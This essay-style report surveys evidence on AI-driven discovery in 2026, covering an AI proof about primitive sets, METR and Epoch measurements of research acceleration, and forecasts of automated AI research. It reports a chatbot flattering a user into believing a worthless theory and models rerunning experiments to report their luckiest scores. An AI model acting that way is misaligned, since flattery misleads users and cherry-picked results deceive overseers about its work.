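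AI companies announce a famous proof because it advertises their model, but they have good reason to keep a cheaper way of training models from competitors. They do announce some improvements to their own software. METR quotes Google DeepMind's statement that AlphaEvolve sped up one important component of Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. There are probably similar gains that no company has mentioned. Outsiders can't easily look for them with the same tools, because Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with developing leading models. Former employees or rival companies may eventually reveal what was found, but for now the number of such gains is unknown.

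### What Tao saw in the proof

Price's proof contained a discovery that was larger than the answer to his question. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {4, 6, 9}, in which no number divides another. Erdős gave each set $A$ a score:

$$f(A) = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}.$$

The primes have the highest score, about 1.64. The conjecture was that if all the numbers in a set are very large, the score can't be much more than 1. Lichtman had lowered the limit to about 1.40.

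Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain the new method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. It divides a number $n$ by a randomly chosen prime power that goes into it, where each power of a prime $p$ has probability $\log p / \log n$. For 12, the probabilities are 28% for 2, 28% for 4 and 44% for 3, which add up to 100% because $\log 2 + \log 2 + \log 3 = \log 12$. Repeating the step produces a path down to 1, such as 12, 4, 2, 1.

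Each number on a path divides all the numbers before it, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The process can also run upwards from 1 so that it reaches each large number $n$ with probability very close to $1/(n \log n)$. Since no path meets the set twice, the probabilities of reaching its members can't add up to more than 1. Their sum is almost exactly the set's score, which proves the conjecture.

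Mathematicians call a random process like this, in which the next step depends only on the current position, a Markov chain. Earlier work on primitive sets had implicitly used one that always divides by the largest prime factor. That choice makes the bound worse by a factor of about 1.78. The new chain avoids this loss, and nobody seems to have tried it in the years since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

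Tao saw that the model's proof had exposed a closer link between Markov chains and the anatomy of integers (the study of how numbers break up into primes) than anyone had spelled out, though the proof didn't present it that way. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was quite poor and that an expert had to sift through it. The published summary of the model's reasoning omits the crucial idea, the rule for choosing prime powers. One mathematician in the discussion on Bloom's page said that routine steps tend to get more space in AI proofs than original ones.

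After people recognised the link, Alexeev and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, used it to settle several more conjectures and find shorter proofs of known theorems. They state what AI contributed to most of the main results. GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proof of one of the other conjectures in a similar run without human help. For an older theorem, people supplied the chain and suggested two key lemmas.

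Two of the ten extra runs contained another useful idea, which was to build their paths using random timers attached to the primes. Tao developed this into a process in which a number gains or loses prime factors over time, and on his blog What's new (2026) he suggests studying numbers in this way more generally. Arb Research had made the runs to find out whether the first success was luck, and otherwise nobody would have had a reason to read ten more proofs of a theorem already proved.

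The case is limited evidence of hidden discoveries. Earlier papers contained hints of the link, and Tao thought it too soon to judge its long-term importance. An output can also contain a good idea without anyone having discovered it. A program that prints every pair of medical concepts will print fish oil next to Raynaud's. GPT-5.4 Pro did much more than that by choosing the right chain and building a proof on it, but people worked out what else the chain could be used for. To find out how often outputs contain hidden discoveries, specialists would have to read a random sample of old ones, including failed proofs, without knowing which had attracted attention.

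### Breakthroughs that aren't real

Few specialists would volunteer for that job, because they have already received so many false discoveries generated by chatbots. In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, had spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT and had come to believe he had invented a new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him. He gave up the belief after describing the theory to Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly wrong.

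Training on human approval can make a model too ready to agree, and praise from such a model carries hardly any information. If it praises 99% of sound theories and 95% of worthless ones, its praise raises the odds that a theory is sound by only about 4%. If 10,000 people write to mathematicians about theories that a chatbot has praised, and five of the theories are right, reading each letter for an hour would take about five working years, or one year for each real discovery. Mathematicians sensibly stop reading such letters, so the five discoveries go unread too.

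Trained authors add to the problem. In Castelvecchi (2026), *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Lauren Williams of Harvard says that models can write proofs that look convincing and take a long time to refute. She helps organise First Proof, which tests AI on research questions whose answers are known only to the people who set them. In its February 2026 trial, nearly all the solutions were in ordinary language, and three months later it was still unclear whether some were correct. Price and Barreto ask ChatGPT to find errors in its own proofs and try again until it finds none. This helps, but models miss many errors, report others that don't exist, and judge novelty poorly. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks authors to make reviewing easier with precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.

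Price is an exception to the common view in 2025 that only people who could do the research themselves could use a model for it. The reasoning was that they would have to check every step. But Price was fortunate that his claim answered a question specialists already cared about, so they could see at once why it mattered. Barreto could also show it to them, and a version of the proof could be checked in Lean. A chatbot user with a sound new hypothesis about migraine would have none of these advantages.

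### How much of the puzzle this can explain

Missing credit explains almost none of the shortage before 2025. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, by Caparelli Piochi, cites an analysis of 950,000 papers from 2023 and 2024, which estimated that 9% to 16% involved AI while fewer than 3% disclosed it. If authors hid discoveries by AI at the same rate, the true number would be at least three to five times the reported number, but the reported number was close to zero. Most of the undisclosed use was probably help with writing. A major discovery would also have been hard to keep quiet, because every AI company wanted one to announce.

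Failure to ask models for discoveries explains more of the shortage, though mainly for connections between separate literatures. Price and Barreto began giving randomly chosen Erdős problems to a free version of ChatGPT only in late 2025, so a model may have been able to solve some problems on public lists for weeks or months before anybody tried. That delay is too short to explain the shortage in earlier years. Nobody can put a similar limit on the delay for connections between two medical literatures, because few people had searched for them systematically. As a rough guess, discoveries that nobody requested, credited or noticed account for a tenth of the shortage before 2025, and most of that tenth is connections that nobody requested.

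Since 2025 the public record has probably understated what models find by much more. In the fields De Bie read, up to 62% of the papers with mathematical help from AI may not say so. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that a model can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help, so the number of results depends partly on how many questions people ask. Tao points out that AI has made generating and verifying proofs much faster, but experts still take a long time to digest them. As long as models write proofs faster than people can absorb them, more ideas like the one in Price's proof will go unnoticed.

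Hidden discoveries on the scale of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are much less likely. In May 2026 Daniel Litt, who follows AI's mathematical results closely, was still puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning weren't making big discoveries. If others had been making them in secret for years, a specialist like Litt would probably have heard rumours.

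## 2026: where discovery sped up and where it did not

Counting AI's discoveries from acknowledgements misses those where authors don't mention AI's help. METR's August 2026 survey, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, avoided this problem by counting public discoveries regardless of who made them. It gathered records going back years and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when METR thought the effects of AI might first become visible. If models were adding a lot, the trends should have become steeper, even if the people they helped never mentioned them.

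Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI, however, and AI may be contributing even where the pace hasn't changed. In fields such as computer chips, where each advance is harder than the last, researchers may need AI's help just to keep up the old pace. AI agents also collected and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain despite its audit.

### Software flaws

The sharpest change was in the discovery of security flaws. The table gives METR's counts for cURL (a program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices), OpenSSL (which encrypts much internet traffic), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The yearly pace assumes the same rate for the rest of 2026.

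| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

The number of flaws above low severity also rose. cURL had 2 among its 9 flaws from 2025 and 14 among its 36 from 2026. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, over three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in April. But the cURL flaws credited to AI were less serious than the rest, with 12 of the 15 rated low.

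Very few of the flaws found in Microsoft's products are credited to AI. People may have searched harder because they feared attackers would use AI, but some flaws found with AI probably also went uncredited. Microsoft told customers in July to expect more fixes because AI was helping defenders find more problems.

The pace at cURL continued into the autumn. On 9 October its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had 24 flaws waiting for the next release, a record for one release cycle (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 9, 2026*). Two weeks later he had confirmed 13 more and was receiving about ten reports a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). That brought the year's total to at least 73, including 36 from the first half. On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service sent him 45 more claimed flaws in one email and rated 44 of them low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

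The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck recorded 45% more published flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. METR found a similar pattern in US government records. By early August, the national database listed as many flaws for 2026 as for all of 2025, while the official list of exploited flaws was growing clearly more slowly. A doubling of known flaws therefore doesn't mean that people have averted twice as much danger. Finding a flaw that nobody has exploited can still be worthwhile, because people can fix it before an attack, which may come years after disclosure.

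### Mathematics

In August, METR thought progress in mathematics had probably sped up but found this hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint archive averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Submissions can rise because people write papers faster, even if they make no more discoveries, so METR also looked at lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up beforehand.

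Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Mathematicians and models then solved two more problems and half of another in the eight months after Green's last revision. This is weak evidence of a speedup, because at the old rate there would still be about a 13% chance of three or more solutions in eight months. Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems is much longer, and solutions clearly increased in 2026. But METR had to infer the solution dates from the papers cited, against Bloom's advice, and it found an earlier increase in 2024 that it couldn't explain.

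The autumn results make the case much stronger. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale listed 18 problems for the next century. By METR's count, people had resolved four of them by the end of 2025. AI then helped resolve four more in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and the question of a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. If solutions arrived at random at the pre-2026 rate, a year with four or more would occur about once in 60,000 years.

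Progress on famous lists of open problems probably exaggerates the general speed-up, because AI companies choose famous problems for the publicity. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, gets much less attention. Researchers had resolved 17 by August, 13 of them by 2010, and METR found that none of the 17 were credited to AI.

### Speed records

METR also collected seven long records of people making algorithms more efficient, and none had a clear change of slope.

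| Record | What people try to improve | Progress up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | About 700-fold since 2019; five contributions credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | AI set the latest accepted record, cutting 2.59 seconds by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
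| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a public library of planning problems | Most improvements came in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication | Exponent in the best proved limit on the number of steps | From 2.3737 to 2.371339 since 2010 |

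The two contests with AI contributions are hard to interpret. Progress on nanoGPT almost stopped between January and August 2025 and then became regular. METR thinks uncredited AI contributions might explain the regular progress, but credited ones were a fairly small share of the total. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek joked that people had spent so many tokens on nanoGPT for so little that we have "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". The CIFAR-10 record was a real improvement, but not a large one compared with earlier records.

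Some AI discoveries don't affect these measures. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications corresponds to an exponent of about 2.79, far above the best proved upper bound. The linear programming algorithm of November 2026 is a major advance in theory, but it would affect Gurobi's record only if it also ran faster in practice.

Later evidence suggests that newer models do help people optimise programs. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on a single task, and it compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

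### Medicine, chemistry and physics

METR's survey has no series for medicine, chemistry or physics, where most work has no single score. Its chart of what various technologies cost over time ends in 2013, so it can serve only as a baseline.

The number of new drugs approved in the US, roughly 50 a year, is a poor measure of recent progress because a drug usually takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to approval. Even if models had doubled the supply of good drug candidates in January 2026, approvals that year would have looked the same. Laboratory results from systems such as Robin are evidence that models can contribute to biology, but they don't show whether biology as a whole has sped up.

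### METR's four explanations

METR suggests that people may have spent more on some subjects than on others, that some subjects may be harder for models, that companies may be keeping discoveries secret, and that the data may be better for some subjects. It hasn't yet tested these ideas in detail.

Increased spending fits the surge in discovered software flaws well. In April Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, and other companies have similar programmes. At cURL, more searching kept producing more flaws. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools could find nothing more. The security company AISLE then used its own system to find six flaws within days, according to its account in Fort (2026), *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*,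 confirms that by mid-October AISLE had found 35 published flaws in about a year, more than any other group or person ever had. But a lack of spending can't explain the results on nanoGPT, where people spent heavily. It is also an odd explanation for optimisation in general, since TTT-Discover had set records for about $500 a run.

The type of measurement may matter more. Every new flaw adds one to the count, while an attempt at a speed record counts only if it beats all earlier ones. If $n$ attempts are independent and equally good, the $k$th has a $1/k$ chance of being a record, so the expected number of records is

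$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k} \approx \ln n + 0.58.$$

The first 1,000 attempts should produce about 7.5 records and the next 1,000 only 0.7 more. Doubling the effort could double the number of flaws found, as long as plenty remain. Real contestants build on each other's work, so they do better than this formula predicts, but a large increase in AI effort could still have only a small effect on a record that experts have worked on for years.

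Measurable progress can also be slow or expensive to confirm. A change to the chess engine Stockfish worth one rating point raises its expected score by about 0.14 percentage points, and distinguishing that gain from luck can take 100,000 games or more. A test that needs so many games is less useful to a model than a proof checker.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether models find such work difficult. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training models, then compared their results with a method that people had published but the models hadn't seen. Sol's technique, apparently copied from older methods, achieved 35% of the published method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for its slower training. Fable's technique gave no improvement.

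Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and reported the luckiest results. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. A numerical score alone doesn't make a good verifier, because a model can exploit noise in the score.

Training may explain some of the difference too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks, without outside tools. Its answers are also easy to check, but Epoch AI points out that companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so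 it could have missed a change in pace.

Companies could plausibly be keeping methods of building AI secret. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic is evidently keeping some information secret, which may include faster algorithms. But it is hard to see why a company would hide a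 stronger chess program or a better limit for matrix multiplication, since either would be good publicity.

METR's suggestion that poor data could hide an acceleration explains the least, because some of the best data comes from the records that didn't accelerate. For example, a third party plays every development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. METR did find signs of a speed-up in mathematics, where the data is much worse. Poor data could still hide an acceleration in Gurobi's record, because four annual figures are too few to reveal a recent change.

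### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well models do on tasks with checkable answers and how well they do on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but object to judging its progress in research mainly by tasks that a program can score.

Their main evidence comes from a study they helped conduct, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It used the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, one on controlling a chatbot's personality and one on detecting faults in a type of neural network. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work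 as they would a conference submission.

The agent did all the engineering without help, but its two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agent proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken, and the first paper's highest mark was for originality, at 3 out of 4. But the agent rejected those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It dropped its most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of its budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, it added caveats instead of changing its approach.

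Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold to check whether the original scaffold had caused the failures, and nearly all of the same failures appeared.

This is good evidence of a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on checkable ones. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store, needing human help only once, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. Publishing an app takes many unscripted steps,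 but Apple's acceptance is a clear test of success, so the result doesn't show that the agent could judge a research question.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work provide the best evidence against a growing gap. In October the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Three weeks later, Hong reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, although it still fell short of the standard for employees. The rounds may not be fully comparable, but a 17-point rise would be unlikely if open-ended ability were not improving. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 65% in the later round, even though it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. So a model can do well on ordinary benchmarks without doing equally well on open-ended work, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, but at least one company has found a way to improve open-ended ability quickly.

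## Whether automating AI research needs original discovery, and what forecasters conclude

AI companies want to automate AI research because better models could then help build even better ones. Forecasters call this loop recursive self-improvement. How soon it starts and how far it goes depend partly on how much original discovery AI research needs.

### The tasks in AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that models learn faster if they see easy text before hard text. Someone has to decide that the idea is worth testing, design a fair comparison, write code to sort the text, start the training runs, monitor them for faults, and work out what the results mean. Choosing the idea takes taste, and explaining an odd result may take originality, but most of the steps in between are engineering.

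In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its agents handle tasks from its researchers. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model for users).

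A lack of originality doesn't explain that last figure, because writing inference code doesn't require thinking of a new question, and a test can show whether the code works. The task may be hard only because the code has many parts that must fit together.

OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

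Agents have also taken projects from idea to result. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI had its system AI Scientist-v2 devise, run and write up experiments. People picked three of the resulting papers, and Sakana submitted them to a workshop at the ICLR conference with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. That paper reported that a training method hadn't helped, and the workshop specialised in disappointing results. The agent in Kirgis's later study had to answer harder questions, and both of its papers deserved clear rejections.

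Agents do better when they have a number to improve. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to tune the training program of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of these corrected oversights in Karpathy's code, and none introduced a new concept, but he had missed them despite spending a long time tuning the program by hand. If most progress in AI came from changes like these, models could automate a lot of it without original ideas.

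### How much past progress came from a few ideas

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated, using published results from 2012 to 2023, that better training methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But growth in computing power contributed more to performance than better methods did.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gain from better methods to particular inventions. They started from an estimate that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without important improvements to measure how much computing each one saved. Together, these improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. Others from the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving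 more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

Much of the rest came from one change, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so small experiments had not shown its value. Suppose two designs perform equally well with $10^{17}$ computing steps, and the newer one's relative efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in steps. At $10^{23}$ steps, the newer design is about 17 times as efficient, but a team that tested both at $10^{16}$ steps would conclude that it was worse.

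When Gundlach and colleagues projected their results to the largest models, two changes accounted for 91% of the gain. One was the transformer. The other came from DeepMind researchers, who trained more than 400 models in 2022 and found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text.

The transformer's central mechanism, attention, was already in use in 2014. The 2017 design kept attention, dropped the step-by-step processing around it, and scored better on translation. This was a very good idea, but it recombined known parts and had a clear test. The 2022 result was a careful measurement. Neither came from a lone thinker inventing a concept from nothing, and both resemble the discoveries that models made in 2026 more than they resemble general relativity.

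*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the gains depended on scale but suggests another reason why. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they knew they would soon have more computing power. If the supply had been fixed, they might have looked for and found methods that save computing at the scale they had. The experiments also covered only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, which mattered a great deal for the successes of 2026.

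The distinction matters for automation. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, $A$, by the computing power used in training, $T$, to get a measure of capability:

$$C = A \cdot T.$$

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

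If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, both formulas give 10,000. If automated researchers raise $A$ to 1,000, capability rises to 100,000 under the first formula and doesn't change under the second. Reality is probably somewhere between the two. The closer it is to the second, the less a burst of good ideas can raise capability before someone builds more data centres.

### Why faster researchers still wait for chips

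Computing power also limits how many ideas anyone can test. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment uses 100 chips for a week. The laboratory can run 100 experiments a week, but its 50 researchers prepare only one each, so half of the chips are idle. If AI makes the researchers ten times as fast, they can prepare 500 experiments a week, but the chips can still run only 100, so the laboratory completes only twice as many as before.

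Better engineering can raise that limit without any new concept. If agents rewrite the code so that each experiment needs half the computing time, the same chips can run 200 a week. METR set this kind of task in its pilot with Claude Fable 5.

Better taste in choosing experiments can also raise the output. Suppose one in 20 of the laboratory's 500 planned experiments would lead to an improvement. If it picks 100 at random, it will find about five improvements a week. With perfect taste, it would include all of the roughly 25 good experiments in its 100 and find about 25 improvements. Researchers who are fast but undiscriminating therefore soon stop adding anything, while good judgement becomes more valuable as the number of ideas to choose from grows.

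The laboratory could also run each experiment on ten chips instead of 100, which would allow 1,000 experiments a week. Small experiments work for testing a bug fix or a faster piece of code. They are risky for testing a new design, because the laboratory might reject one whose advantage appears only at scale, as the comparison of the transformer with its predecessor shows.

### METR's time horizons and what they measure

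The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is METR's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. An agent's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. That time indicates how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs.

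In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. In their November 2026 report for METR, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach 160 hours, or about a month of work, around August 2027.

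A month-long horizon wouldn't mean that a model could replace an employee for a month. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times are new to each task, so they are more like freelancers than staff who know the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

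*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also questions the measure. It analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast by only a little over four months.

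Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam compares extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80% success. The extrapolated horizon for September is about 27 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and Google's is about nine minutes. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to score them.

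A factor of 133 is about seven doublings. If the horizon on real work grew at the same rate as the horizon on benchmarks, it would lag by roughly two years, which would delay automated research without preventing it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. If he is right, the delay is getting longer. However, this is only four months of data from one company, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, hasn't published similar data.

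An 80% success standard is also harder to meet when some tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are too vague or broken for anyone to finish, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents can finish almost half of the tasks that take two to four hours but reach 80% only on very short ones.

These disputes are mostly about reliability and context. The tests of judgement in METR's report relate more directly to discovery. The models did badly at designing evaluations and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor welcomed these tests and told MIT Technology Review that the results didn't surprise him.

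### A doubling at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop the pace from rising further. Readers can't check that finding, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

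Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic defines the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the confidential version.

A doubling of overall progress is more impressive than it sounds, because AI helps with research but doesn't directly supply more chips. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) gives the example of the Los Alamos physicists, who wouldn't have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

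*My picture of the present in AI* allows a rough calculation. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by about 1.15 times. If progress is proportional to research labour raised to some power $a$, then

$$1.6^{a} = 1.15,$$

which makes $a$ about 0.3. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic. On this formula, labour would have to be about six times as productive to have that effect. That is a lot for a company whose staff still direct the work. AI might also be helping people to choose better experiments or get more out of the chips, or METR's estimate might be too high. Nobody outside can yet tell which.

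### AI 2027 and the gap that taste leaves

In the *AI 2027* scenario, companies automate coding before research taste. In March 2027, AI systems can do all the work of the best programmers, and algorithms improve about five times as fast as they would with people alone. By August, the systems can do all of AI research, and algorithms improve about 25 times as fast.

A model without taste could speed up the research that leads to one with it. Suppose human researchers would need another four years to teach models taste. The work would take almost ten months at five times the normal pace and about two months at 25 times. If the pace rose from five to 25 times along the way, five months would be a reasonable estimate. But if teaching taste would take people 40 years, it would still take eight years at five times the normal pace. The scenario therefore doesn't need models to make original discoveries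 at the beginning, but it does need researchers to be fairly close to teaching them taste.

The forecasters have since moved their dates several times. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as one if a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

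By August the group no longer wanted to rely so heavily on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. They prefer to measure the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and to extrapolate the amount above 1. If programmers are 1.5 times as fast, that amount is 0.5, and doubling it repeatedly makes them 2, 3, 5 and 9 times as fast. This measures useful work more directly than a benchmark does, but much of the data comes from programmers' own estimates.

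METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. In November, all six forecasters behind the new update wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The six forecasters also think the current speed-up puts reality about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

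Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them give mid-2028. In the most elaborate method, they ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

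This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's report or on data from the same company. The filter has a problem of its own. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. Keeping only those runs treats METR's uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the prior chance is 4%, and METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is real is then

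$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 25\%.$$

The forecasters now suspect that the 4% was much too low, and other evidence from inside the companies suggests the same. They say they haven't worked out why their model was wrong. Until they do, the model's prediction of February 2027 deserves less weight than their broader judgement that 2027 is likely.

### Other forecasts

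Patel thought the shortage of discoveries suggested a longer wait followed by a more abrupt change. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. Copies of such a system could pool what they learn, which would make the change even more abrupt.

The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against a long wait and for an abrupt change. Once models became better at reasoning, they could immediately use their breadth of knowledge. Claude, for example, drew on methods from across number theory when it and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Breadth may be worth less in AI research, because the field is young enough for a good researcher to know most of its main ideas, and testing each new combination takes computing power.

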